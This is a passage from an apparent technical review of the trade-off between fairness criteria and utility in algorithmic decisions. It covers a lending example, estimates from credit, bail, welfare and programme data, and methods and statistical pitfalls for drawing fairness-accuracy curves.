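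If the decision maker refuses someone with a 90% chance of disease, it loses 0.85 in utility and the group's total benefit falls by 0.8, a loss of 1.06 per unit of reduction. If it refuses someone with a 60% chance, it loses only 0.4, but the total falls by only 0.2, a loss of 2 per unit. Refusing the patients most likely to have the disease therefore loses less utility for the same reduction, because they would have benefited most. Wilms and Heitz found that a rule that refuses these patients first reaches perfect equality with much higher utility for the decision maker than any rule that gives them priority in both groups.

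The lending example shows the earlier stage of the same process. With the values used earlier (+1 for a borrower who repays, −3 for one who defaults), the unconstrained rule leaves B's average benefit 0.18 below A's. The lender could close this gap by refusing everyone in B's middle cell, who lose on average by borrowing, but that would cost 6. Lending to about eight people in A's lowest cell would cost only 4.9. Each of these loans costs the lender 0.6 and harms the borrower by 2.2 on average, which lowers A's average benefit to B's. Requiring only equal average benefit can therefore give a lender a reason to harm borrowers, even though the measure counts consequences for people.

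The theorem allows only one fairness score at a time. Wilms and Heitz say it therefore doesn't cover equalised odds, which means it doesn't cover balance of decisions either. It also assumes that everyone in a group has the same stakes.

### An algorithm that imitated group-specific thresholds

Wilms and Heitz expect any method that searches for the best trade-off to move towards group-specific thresholds, even if it isn't given group membership. They tested this on the Adult dataset, a set of US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They measured unfairness as the difference in approval rates between two groups, so the experiment bears more directly on demographic parity than on equality of opportunity.

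They compared their own method with PF-SMG, an algorithm by Liu and Vicente designed to reduce prediction error and unfairness together during training. Their method trained a standard logistic regression without the group attribute, then searched 10,000 pairs of thresholds, with one threshold for each group. PF-SMG never used group membership to make a decision. On a test set of about 40,000 people, the pairs of thresholds gave a clearly better trade-off.

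Access to the group attribute doesn't fully explain this advantage. At the point of highest accuracy, the best threshold is 0.5 for both groups, so knowing someone's group doesn't help. PF-SMG was still less accurate there. Its decisions changed gradually around 0.5, while the best rule switches sharply from refusal to approval.

To see how PF-SMG became fairer, Wilms and Heitz sorted people by their predicted probability of a high income and calculated what share of each group the method approved at each level. At its most accurate setting, it treated the two groups alike. When the difference in approval rates had to fall to five percentage points, it approved people from one group at lower probabilities than people from the other. In effect, it applied a different threshold to each group, though not a sharp one, presumably by using features correlated with group membership.

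The probabilities came from Wilms and Heitz's own model, so some of this pattern could reflect disagreement between the two models. That explanation is less likely because the pattern was absent at the most accurate setting. Still, the observation comes from one algorithm on one dataset, and Wilms and Heitz call it anecdotal. An algorithm can also imitate group-specific thresholds only to the extent that its features reveal group membership. The three cells in the lending example reveal too little, so the group-blind lender refuses its best applicants.

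## How large has the cost been in real data?

Some researchers found no measurable cost in real data, while others found that equalising error rates exactly would cost a lender more than a third of its profit. That range is almost as wide as the one in the invented example, where equality of opportunity costs the lender 5% of its earnings if it may use group-specific thresholds and 46% if it may not.

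### Credit scores

The best-known estimate comes from Hardt and colleagues, who used 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, ranging from 300 to 850. They counted as a defaulter anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The groups were Asian, black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic borrowers.

To turn decisions into profit, they imagined a lender that breaks even when 82% of its borrowers repay. This is the repayment rate at a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans. It implies that a default costs 82/18, or about 4.6 times, what a repaid loan earns. The most profitable rule sets a threshold for each race at the score where 82% of that race's borrowers repay. Other rules earn less:

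| Rule | Share of maximum profit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all races | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% | 7.2% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% | 19.8% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% | 30.2% |

Equalised odds costs the lender almost three times as much as equality of opportunity. This is because the scores predict default best for white borrowers, who are the majority, and only equality of opportunity lets the lender use this extra accuracy. The lender is also more cautious under equalised odds, so people who would repay are slightly less likely to get a loan, whichever group they belong to.

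These percentages describe an imaginary lender. The 82% refers to default on any account, but only about 2% of new loans at that score would default. Hardt and colleagues used the broader definition because it makes the difference between the two criteria easier to see. A real lender with the same cut-off would have different payoffs and perhaps a very different cost.

They also recalculated the shares for other break-even rates, but published the results only as a graph. In the lending example, equality of opportunity costs 5% of earnings and balance costs 8% when the break-even rate is 50%. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the break-even rate is 80%, and the costs rise to 30% and 47%. All of the lender's profit then comes from the top cell, where A's lead among repayers is largest. A lender that broke even below 20% would approve everyone, so neither criterion would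 cost anything.

### Bail decisions in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured how much violent crime increases when fairness criteria are enforced. They took the records of 3,377 black and white defendants from ProPublica's data and trained a model to predict who would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. The model did not use race and was slightly more accurate than COMPAS. Every rule they compared detains 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk, so a worse rule releases more of the dangerous defendants.

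The safest rule detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who would not commit a violent crime, it detains 32% and 14%. Removing these differences had the following estimated effects, averaged over 100 random splits of the data:

| Criterion | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom the safest rule would release |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
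| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Demographic parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

In bail decisions, equality of opportunity means equal false positive rates. A court that detains 30% of 3,377 people holds about 1,013. To equalise false positive rates, it would have to release about 142 of them and detain 142 lower-risk people instead.

The 7% isn't comparable with Hardt and colleagues' 7.2% for credit scores, because it is a share of the harm that remains, while theirs is a share of the benefit. If the safest rule prevented 60 of every 100 violent crimes, for instance, a 7% increase in the other 40 would be 2.8 crimes, or 4.7% of the 60 prevented. The sample also probably contains too many reoffenders, because it includes everyone arrested for a violent crime within two years but includes other people only if the records cover two full years. Barenstein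 found a similar fault in ProPublica's own analysis.

### Programmes with few places

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They studied four programmes that can help only a fixed number of people or places. One chose 500 people in Johnson County, Kansas, for mental health outreach before they returned to jail. Another sought the 10,000 students most likely to drop out among about 300,000 in one state of El Salvador. The others were housing inspections in San Jose, California, and a hypothetical scheme to support 1,000 requests on a crowdfunding site for teachers.

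Rodolfa and colleagues used equality of opportunity among people who need help as the fairness criterion, and *precision*, the share of those selected who needed help, as the measure of utility. Without correction, the true positive rate in Kansas was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250%. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each group using data from one period and tested the thresholds on the next. The disparities shrank substantially, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

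For the 500 people in Kansas, one percentage point is five people. The model was right about more than 240 of the 500, so the loss was at most about 2% of the benefit.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that limited capacity keeps the loss small. A programme with few places selects people with very high scores, and those just below the threshold are almost as likely to need help as those just above it, so swapping people across the threshold loses little. In the lending example, the loss can disappear entirely. Suppose the lender has money for only 40 loans. If it picks 40 people at random from the top cell, it approves on average 38.4% of A's repayers and 22.4% of B's. If it instead picks about 24 people from A's top cell and 16 from B's, both true positive rates are 31.9%, and it earns the same 32. Equality of opportunity doesn't reduce the lender's earnings until the lender makes more than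 49 loans, when B's top cell runs out.

However, when Rodolfa and colleagues varied the number of places in Kansas, enforcing fairness didn't reduce precision at any size they tried. This gives their explanation little support, at least within that range. They also suggest that the loss of precision would be larger if the model were much worse at predicting need for one group than for another.

The 250% disparity is also less dramatic than it sounds. Between 15% and 29% of El Salvador's students dropped out each year. If the state was typical, at least 45,000 of its students would have dropped out, and 10,000 places could reach at most 22% of them. When true positive rates are this low, one can be several times another even if they differ by only a few percentage points.

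### Profit from consumer credit

*Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi et al., 2021) compared applicants under 25 with older ones in seven credit datasets, which had between 1,000 and 307,511 applicants. The paper assumed that a repaid loan earns 26.6 cents per euro lent. Its assumptions about defaults imply an average loss of 27.5 cents, so a default costs about as much as a repaid loan earns.

One study applied eight fairness methods to several kinds of model and looked for the best combinations of profit and fairness. Reducing the difference in error rates between age groups to below 0.2 cost an average of 4.9% of profit, and eliminating it cost more than 35%.

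They conclude that a lender can reduce discrimination to a reasonable extent and stay profitable. But a difference of 0.2 is still large, since the gap in true positive rates in the lending example is only 0.158 when the lender ignores fairness.

Some of the methods did much worse than the best combinations. The eight methods reduced profit by 22% on average. One based on Hardt and colleagues' correction for equalised odds reduced it by 60% and made error rates less equal. In theory this correction satisfies the criterion with the smallest possible loss, so most of that 60% must come from the method's failure on new data.

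### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates roughly zero loss of utility on Give Me Some Credit, one of the seven datasets that Kozodoi and colleagues used. The dataset covers 150,000 borrowers, 6.7% of whom fell seriously behind on a debt within two years. When Song and colleagues penalised the difference in true positive rates between borrowers under 25 and older ones, the difference fell from 0.127 to 0.0015. Their measure of loss, which counts a missed default as four times as bad as a false alarm, went from 0.0401 to 0.0399.

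We can infer little about access to loans from this result. The positive class is default, so the criterion gives future defaulters the same chance of detection whatever their age. It doesn't compare how often good borrowers of different ages get loans. The penalty also pushes the model towards flagging people who resemble young borrowers, so a lender that used it would probably refuse more of these people.

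The group is also very small. Only 1.4% of the borrowers were under 25, and about 217 of those defaulted. A gap of 12.7 points among 217 people is about 28 people, which could hardly affect an average over 150,000.

Results on other standard datasets vary more. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) tested demographic parity and equalised odds on five datasets and reports that accuracy stayed stable, differing by at most 0.06. A drop of 0.06 isn't trivial, since a model whose accuracy fell from 80% to 74% would make 30% more errors. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) found that accuracy on four datasets barely changed under light fairness penalties but dropped visibly under heavy ones. The size of the drop depended on the dataset and on how far the original model was from the fairness target.

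*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) estimated profit, assuming 10% interest and a 70% loss on each default. Demographic parity generally cost more than equality of opportunity, and fairness by race cost more than fairness by gender. But every model lost money. The unconstrained one lost $180,000, and one that left out sensitive attributes lost $154,000. Refusing every applicant would have lost nothing and satisfied both criteria. Because the unconstrained model was so far from the most profitable rule, comparisons with it can't measure what fairness costs.

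Researchers have also begun to test language models as decision makers, though mostly to measure disparities rather than the cost of enforcing fairness criteria. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2025–26), a model reviewed 1,500 pairs of loan applications and approved 27.27% of those with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically black names. These similar rates don't establish balance or equality of opportunity, which depend on who would repay. The lender in the example would also pass this test, because it ignores group membership.

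*Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States. Some ways of writing the data out as text improved predictions but widened the disparities between groups. Adding solved examples to the prompt improved performance by 4.9% to 59.6%, with mixed effects on fairness. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) had more success using a second model to score the first one's reasoning for bias and giving biased reasoning less weight in the final decision. This made decisions fairer in predicting reoffending and moderating social media, and kept accuracy the same or improved it.

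### Systems in use

Evidence from live systems is scarce. The fullest account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which covers Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city's experiment began in 2021, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases.

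Amsterdam tried to equalise the percentage of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged. In the first version, this was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch applicants. False positive rates, which count only people whose applications needed no investigation, were much further apart, at 43.9% and 25.9%. The city's measure made the gap look smaller because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applications in the data needed no investigation.

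The city then reweighted past cases in the training data. In tests, this almost removed the difference between Western and non-Western nationalities. But when the city used the model on real applications from June to August 2023, the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations rose, while the share that found a problem was about the same as under the old process. The city shelved the project that November.

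The city didn't run an uncorrected model alongside the corrected one, so these results don't show how much enforcing fairness reduced utility. The corrected model may have performed badly for other reasons. More than half of the past cases in its training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was therefore too low.

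*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a large online lender, found that adding race and gender to the lender's risk model would correct its miscalibration but violate US fair lending law. Group-specific thresholds would presumably violate it too. Hardt and colleagues' figure of 7.2% depends on such thresholds, so an American lender's loss may be much larger.

### Why do the estimates differ so much?

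The utility lost depends heavily on the size of the initial gap between groups, which reflects differences in base rates and in how risk is spread within each group. The loss grows faster than the gap. When probabilities are smoothly spread, closing a 20-point gap loses roughly four times as much utility as closing a 10-point gap, because about twice as many decisions change and the average loss on each also about doubles.

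The cost also depends on the size of the smaller group, but differently under each criterion. Under equality of opportunity, a lender can move the small group's threshold and leave decisions about almost everyone else unchanged, so the total cost shrinks with the group. Hardt and colleagues point out that under equalised odds, by contrast, poor predictions for even a small group limit the lender's decisions about everyone. This may help explain why Kozodoi and colleagues found such a high cost for exact equality, even though young applicants made up only 2% to 20% of their datasets.

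Another factor is how good the original model was. The theoretical cost is the difference in utility between the best fair rule and the best rule of any kind, but many real systems start well below both. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied American property taxes in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, using 26 million sales in 2,844 counties. Local assessors tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too much tax. When Smith and colleagues gave simulated valuation models more information about each property, accuracy usually improved, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. Only 16% of assessors' offices in a 2019 survey used statistical valuation models, which leaves plenty of room to improve both. The study measures fairness by how evenly the tax falls on cheap and expensive homes, so the result doesn't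 carry over directly to balance.

A correction can also increase disparity when the initial gap is small. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* applied one method to 18 combinations of model and dataset. The method reduced the disparity in nine of the 14 cases where the gap in rates of positive predictions was above 0.2, and increased it in three of the four where the gap was below 0.05. It chooses thresholds that maximise the average accuracy across the two outcome classes, but the study reports the cost in ordinary accuracy, so some of that cost comes from optimising a different measure rather than from enforcing fairness.

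All these estimates also treat the population as fixed, although loans change the people who receive them. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) used credit-score data and assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it. They compared lending rules on the populations that each rule would produce. When the lender's gains and losses came only from the loans it made, rules that gave fairness a small weight looked optimal on the original data but turned out worse for both lender and applicants than some fairer rules. How much weight fairness needed depended on the assumed effects of repayment and default, which they did not measure. When they judged the lender by accuracy instead, it could do better simply because applicants became less creditworthy.

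## How is a trade-off curve drawn from data, and what errors does it contain?

Exact equality of opportunity costs 5% of earnings in the lending example, but this figure is little help to a lender who would accept a small gap. That lender needs a *trade-off curve*, which gives the highest expected utility attainable at each level of fairness violation. We can calculate the curve exactly in the lending example because we know everyone's repayment probability. Researchers who have only a sample of people and a limited set of models must estimate it, and their estimates can be wrong in several ways.

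### Two ways to trace the curve

Dimitrakakis and colleagues combine utility and fairness in a single objective:

(1 − λ) × utility − λ × violation.

The *penalty weight* λ runs from 0, where only utility counts, to 1, where only fairness does. To trace the curve, the lender takes these steps:

1. Choose a series of values for λ.
2. At each value, find the rule that maximises the objective.
3. Measure the utility and violation of each rule, preferably on people whose records played no part in choosing it.
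4. Plot the results.

The other procedure replaces λ with a cap on the violation. The lender maximises utility among rules whose violation is at most, say, five percentage points, then repeats this for other caps. Dimitrakakis and colleagues do not pursue this version, but Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, use it for equalised odds, with caps 0.01 apart. They treat each group's true and false positive rates as the unknowns. Each group's rates must lie in the region its ROC curve allows, and the cap limits how far the rates may differ between groups. Utility is a weighted sum of the rates, so the problem is a *linear program*, which standard software solves quickly.

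Any rule that maximises the penalised objective at some λ below 1 also solves the capped problem whose cap equals the rule's own violation. If another rule had more utility and no more violation, it would have scored higher on the penalised objective.

Conversely, if the lender may randomise, every rule on the curve maximises the penalised objective at some λ. The lender can reach the average of any two rules by flipping a coin, so the curve of utility against the gap is concave. Through every point on the curve, we can therefore draw a straight line with no attainable point above it, and the slope of that line corresponds to a value of λ. Sharma and colleagues prove this result for accuracy.

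Without randomisation, the lender has only 64 rules to choose from, since it must approve or refuse each of the six combinations of cell and group as a whole. The best of them earn much less under a tight cap:

| Largest gap allowed | Highest earnings with randomisation | Highest earnings without |
|---|---|---|
| 15.8 points | 68 | 68 |
| 11.1 points | 67.0 | 62 |
| 5.1 points | 65.6 | 50 |
| 0 | 64.5 | 26 |

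### Why a sweep over λ can skip the middle

The two procedures agree about where the curve is, but they don't always show the same parts of it. In the lending example, the curve is a straight line. It runs from earnings of 0.340 per applicant at a gap of 15.8 points to 0.322 at no gap, and each point of gap closed costs the lender 0.22 units in total. A sweep over λ gives these results:

| λ | Gap in true positive rates | Earnings per applicant |
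|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8 points | 0.340 |
| 0.05 | 15.8 points | 0.340 |
| 0.10 | 15.8 points | 0.340 |
| 0.11 | 0 | 0.322 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.322 |

With the gap written as a fraction, narrowing it by a small amount g lowers earnings per applicant by 0.112 × g. This is worthwhile if λ × g is more than (1 − λ) × 0.112 × g, which is true when λ is above 0.1005. The loss in earnings is the same for each point, so if closing the first point of the gap is worthwhile, closing the last is too. When λ is exactly 0.1005, every rule on the line scores the same, and the software returns whichever one it happens to reach.

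The lender can compromise between the two end points, though someone who saw only those points might miss this. With a cap of five points, it refuses about 12 people in A's middle cell and earns 65.6 in total. A straight line between the end points gives the same total here. In general, if the lender may randomise, the true curve can lie above that line but never below it.

The sweep also misses most of the curve for balance. If the violation is F with p = 1, the sweep finds only the curve's three corners. The lender keeps its unconstrained rule when λ is below 0.047 and adopts the best balanced rule when λ is above 0.203. Between those values, it chooses the best rule under equality of opportunity, which lowers F from 0.393 to 0.040. This removes 90% of the imbalance and reduces utility by 3.5 units, compared with 5.6 for exact balance.

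Squaring the gap in the objective produces points in the middle of the curve. The gap stays at 15.8 points up to a λ of about 0.26, then falls to 5.6 points at λ = 0.5 and to 0.6 points at λ = 0.9. It reaches zero only at λ = 1, where utility no longer counts and refusing everyone is as good as any other fair rule. If repayment probabilities were spread smoothly, the curve would bend, and even the unsquared penalty would give a different point for each λ over part of its range.

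### What does a value of λ mean?

A λ of 0.5 does not mean that utility and fairness count equally. If we divide the objective by 1 − λ, it becomes utility minus λ / (1 − λ) times the violation. The ratio λ / (1 − λ) is therefore a price, in units of utility per unit of violation, and it changes whenever either unit does. The λ at which the lender switches from no correction to full correction depends on how we write down the same earnings and the same gap:

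| Utility | Gap in true positive rates | λ at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per applicant | As a fraction (0.158) | 0.10 |
| Total earnings | As a fraction | 0.96 |
| Total earnings | In percentage points (15.8) | 0.18 |
| Earnings per applicant | In percentage points | 0.001 |

Two studies that both used λ = 0.5 may therefore have enforced fairness to very different degrees. Readers can compare the gap and utility each study achieved, but not the values of λ.

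### Training a model for each point

The lender in the example only has to choose thresholds, but many researchers train a new model for each λ, which introduces another approximation. Standard training adjusts a model in small steps, and most small steps change no decisions, so the error count and the fairness gap stay constant and then jump. Researchers therefore replace both with smooth approximations, called *surrogate losses*, that respond to small steps.

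Song and colleagues give a condition under which a model that minimises the stand-ins also makes the right decisions for the original objective. The condition depends on each stand-in and on how the two fit together, and researchers can check it from the slopes of the two functions at zero. If it fails, more data may not fix the problem, because even the model that minimises the stand-ins can make the wrong decisions. A trade-off curve drawn from such a model may reflect the stand-ins more than the population.

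Training dozens of models also takes a lot of computing time. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, instead train a single neural network that takes λ as an extra input. They draw new values of λ at random throughout training, so the network learns to behave like a different model at each value. They can then trace the curve by varying λ. Training this network took about 105 minutes, compared with roughly 100 minutes for each of 40 separate models, and the curves were similar.

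### Noise from small groups

Measuring a gap in true positive rates requires people in the positive class from both groups. If the lender estimated its gap from one sample of 200 applicants like those in the example, it would have about 67 repayers from A and 46 from B. The 95% margin of error on the 15.8-point gap would be about 13 points either way. The estimated utility loss from closing the gap, 0.018 per applicant, would have a margin of error of 0.041, so the lender couldn't tell whether closing the gap reduced utility at all.

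A larger sample helps only if it includes enough of the smaller group. With 20,000 applicants, of whom 200 came from B, the margin of error on the gap would still be about eight points. Noise also pushes measured gaps upwards at the fair end of the curve, because the size of a gap can't be negative. With that sample, a rule with no true gap would have an average measured gap of about 3.4 points.

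Taufiq and colleagues tested one trained model on two samples of COMPAS test data and got two curves. For accuracies between 62% and 66%, one curve looked clearly less fair than the other. A researcher who didn't know that both curves came from the same model might have concluded that one method was better.

To guard against this, they set aside a *calibration set* of people who played no part in training and use it to draw a confidence band around the curve. One of their methods, Hoeffding's inequality, needs almost no assumptions. With 1,000 people, it gives 95% confidence that a model's true accuracy is within 4.3 percentage points of its measured accuracy.

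The upper edge of the band is more secure than the lower edge. If a trained model reaches a given accuracy, the lowest violation attainable at that accuracy can be no higher than that model's violation. This upper bound holds even if the trained model is poor. A lower bound is harder to establish because nobody knows how far the trained model is from the best one. Taufiq and colleagues estimate this distance by training two more models in the ordinary way and lowering the edge if either one beats the curve. They had to do so for two of 12 curves. The approach is sensible, but two extra models can't rule out a much better one that nobody has trained.

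Results from existing methods were then compared with the band on tabular, image and text data. About 45% of the results from one adversarial training method were worse than the band, as were 35% of those from a post-processing method and 2% of those from separately trained models with a simple penalty. Hardly any results were better than it.

Even if each point on the curve has a 95% chance of lying within its interval, the chance that they all do can be less than 95%. With 40 such points, an average of two would lie outside their intervals. One remedy, which Sharma and colleagues describe, is to fix the values of λ in advance and divide the permitted chance of error among them. With 40 values and 1,000 people, this increases the margin on accuracy from 4.3 percentage points to 6.1. The remedy doesn't work directly if the researcher uses each result to choose the next λ, as Sharma and colleagues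 do in their own search.

### Picking the best of many models

Researchers often train many models, plot them all and draw the curve through the best ones. Some of those models are on the curve by chance. Suppose 50 models all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each is tested on a different 1,000 people. The one that scores highest will typically appear nearly three percentage points more accurate than it is. If all 50 are tested on the same people, their errors are correlated and the exaggeration is smaller but doesn't disappear.

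The same problem arises with thresholds. A lender that picks the two thresholds with the smallest gap in its records will usually find a larger gap among new applicants. Cruz and Hardt avoid both problems by splitting their data into three parts. They train on 60% of the people, choose models and thresholds on another 20%, and report results for the last 20%.

### Which limit does the curve show?

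Most published curves show the best results a researcher achieved with a particular kind of model, and the true limit may be higher. Even the lending example has a different curve for each set of information the lender can use. At a gap of zero, earnings are 64.5 for a lender that uses its full information, 60.3 for one that sees only earlier yes/no decisions, and 36.5 for one that is not allowed to use group membership.

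Sharma and colleagues try to estimate the limit for any rule that may use group membership, without training a classifier for each point. They need only each person's group and a *soft label*, the probability that the person belongs to the positive class. They divide these records into two parts, one to set the thresholds and the other to measure the results:

1. From the first part of the data, estimate how common each group and its positive class are, and calculate the two thresholds for a given λ.
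2. Apply those thresholds to the second part, and use the soft labels to calculate the expected error rate and the gap in true positive rates.
3. Repeat with other values of λ, narrowing the range to approach the desired gap.

The paper proves that the estimates approach the true values as the sample grows. In its bounds, the number of people needed to estimate the thresholds rises with the square of λ, so the fair end of the curve is harder to estimate than the unconstrained end. In tests on simulated data, images that many people had labelled, and the Adult census data, the method's curve had the lowest error at a given gap and varied least over five runs. One competing method appeared to do better on demographic parity, but it calculates a different bound, which may be impossible for any rule to reach.

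The method's main weakness is that it needs accurate soft labels. On the Adult data, these came from a logistic regression, so the curve shows the best trade-off achievable with that model's scores, which may differ from the limit for the population. Overconfident scores make the limit look too good. If the lender believed that applicants in its middle cell repaid 80% of the time instead of 60%, it would calculate maximum earnings of 92 instead of 68. The theory also assumes that probabilities are spread smoothly, so it does not cover the lending example, where the search over λ would jump between the ends of the line.

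Missing outcomes cause a different problem. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and those people aren't typical of all applicants. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, work out which curves remain possible when the missing outcomes could be almost anything. In some cases they can still show that an existing rule is not on the curve, and construct one that is more accurate for both groups and at least as fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. To identify a single curve, they must assume that the recorded features explain who was selected, and that people with any given features had some chance of selection. The second assumption is false if the lender uses a strict cut-off.

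An earlier paper, *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024), covers the case where all outcomes are known. It uses the fact that a convex set's extent in each direction, which a sweep over weights measures, completely determines the set. This gives statistical tests for questions such as whether a less discriminatory alternative to an existing algorithm exists, or whether the best rule would ignore a particular feature.

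### Aiming at one point and landing on another

A decision maker who picks a point on the curve and builds a model from limited data will usually miss that point, even with a good procedure. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, work out by how much. They study two groups, red and blue, that must share one linear model, as American lending law is often taken to require. They measure unfairness as the difference between the groups' average squared errors, so the results don't directly concern balance or equality of opportunity. They also use λ differently, as the weight on the red group's error, with 1 − λ on the blue group's, and raising it can make the model either more or less fair.

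They find that a small change in the planner's total loss can hide larger changes in each group's error. Suppose limited data shift the model's coefficients by a small amount, ε. The weighted error rises only in proportion to ε², because the planned coefficients minimize it. But each group's own error generally changes in proportion to ε, rising for one group and falling for the other. If ε is 0.1, the planner may lose about 0.01 overall while one group loses about 0.1 and the other gains about as much. In a simplified case with large samples, a given group ends up better off than planned about half the time.

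They also bound the error along the whole curve at once. With high probability, and for every λ, the groups' actual errors differ from the planned ones by at most a constant times

√((d + log(8/δ)) / n_red) + √((d + log(8/δ)) / n_blue),

plus smaller terms. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of people sampled from each group, and δ is roughly the chance that the bound fails. Since the bound covers every λ, the planner may look at the estimated curve before choosing a point. The smaller group dominates. With 10,000 red and 100 blue people, doubling the red sample lowers this sum by about 3%, while doubling the blue sample lowers it by about 27%. The constant depends on unknown features of the population, so the formula shows how quickly the error shrinks but doesn't give a band that one could draw on a graph.

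When dividing a fixed sampling budget between the groups, a planner that already knows how features vary within each group, for example from a large file of applications, should sample more from the group with noisier outcomes, more varied features or a higher weight. If the planner has to learn this from the same sample, and the groups differ a lot in how features predict outcomes, the best split is closer to equal numbers from each group.

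In simulations, the estimated models behaved as if the planner had chosen a less extreme λ. When the planner put very little weight on one group, the result was closest to a point on the true curve that gave that group more weight. Fallah and colleagues derive similar effects for logistic regression, but only as an approximation for large samples.

### Comparing fairness methods on one curve

Hardt and colleagues proposed group-specific thresholds in 2016, and hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on them. Cruz and Hardt tested these claims in 2023 and found that many of the comparisons were unfair to the older method.

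Researchers usually applied post-processing to equalise error rates exactly, while the newer methods left a gap. In the lending example, a new method that earned 65.2 with a five-point gap would be worse than thresholds with the same gap, which earn 65.6. But compared with exact equality of opportunity, which earns 64.5, the new method would look more profitable and almost as fair.

The other error is comparing methods that started from different models. A new method may outperform the others only because it uses a better predictor. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt use *unprocessing*. They take a model trained to be fair, keep its scores, and choose new thresholds for each group that maximise accuracy without any fairness requirement. This shows how accurate the underlying scores are, so they can compare all models on equal terms.

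They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, five of them from the US Census Bureau's household survey, and measured unfairness as the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. On each of the five survey datasets, they took the model that was most accurate after unprocessing and traced a curve by changing only its thresholds. No other model was clearly above that curve, allowing for 95% confidence intervals. They calculated the intervals by *bootstrapping*, which means repeating the measurement on many random resamples of the test data.

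Fairness training can still be useful. On three of the five survey datasets, the most accurate scores came from a model trained or prepared with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing time may be one reason, since some of these methods take ten times as long to train. Their study covers only tabular data and allows a different threshold for each group, which some decision makers can't use.

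A later benchmark, *ABCFair* (2024), found that the ranking of fairness methods depends on whether one judges their final decisions or their scores. Cruz and Hardt's software, which produces decisions, did much worse when judged on scores. Papers also still compare methods at single points. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports an accuracy of 83.3% on the Adult data for its own method and 80.3% for post-processing. The gaps in true positive rates were about the same, at 2.3 and 2.1 points, so the comparison avoids the first error. But without the accuracy of each underlying model before correction, we can't tell how much of the three-point difference in accuracy comes from the fairness method.

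Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, try to combine the two approaches. A company may want to change its fairness target after training a model, for instance because a regulator tightened the rules. It can do this by quickly searching for new thresholds, but the resulting trade-off may be poor if the model's scores weren't designed for this.

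Sakata and Fukuchi focus on the people who get different decisions under the fairest rule and the most accurate one. As the lender relaxes its fairness target, it regains accuracy by switching these people back to the most accurate rule's decisions. If their scores are mostly near the fairest threshold, a small relaxation regains most of the accuracy. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore train the model to move those scores towards that threshold while still predicting well. They then adjust the thresholds as usual, so one model provides the whole curve.

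They measured unfairness as the gap in approval rates, so their results concern demographic parity. To compare whole curves, they used *hypervolume*, the area between a curve and a point that stands for the worst result. A larger area is better:

| Dataset | New method | Ordinary thresholds | One network with λ as input | Best method that needs retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs) | 0.820 | 0.726 | 0.607 | 0.773 |
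| UTKFace (photographs) | 0.858 | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.888 |
| Adult (census records) | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.649 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS (court records) | 0.816 | 0.760 | 0.644 | 0.841 |

Sakata and Fukuchi's method shows its clearest gain over ordinary thresholds on CelebA. On Adult, the difference is less than half the standard deviation between runs. This is compatible with Cruz and Hardt's finding for tabular data, where ordinary training may already produce nearly the best possible scores. A curve can have a high hypervolume despite bad stretches, so Sakata and Fukuchi also report a second area that grows when a method produces poor points. Their method had the smallest such area on all four datasets, though only by a small margin on Adult. The method doesn't yet handle equalised odds or more than two groups.

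### What a published curve should state

A reader needs more than the picture to interpret a trade-off curve. For the lending example, the necessary information would fit in a short table:

| Item | Lending example |
|---|---|
| Utility | Expected earnings per applicant (+1 for a repaid loan, −1 for a default) |
| Violation | Difference in true positive rates, in percentage points |
| Permitted rules | Different thresholds for each group, with randomisation |
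| Information used | Group and one of three repayment probabilities |
| Procedure | Highest earnings under each cap on the gap |
| Best result without a fairness constraint | 0.340 per applicant, with a gap of 15.8 points |
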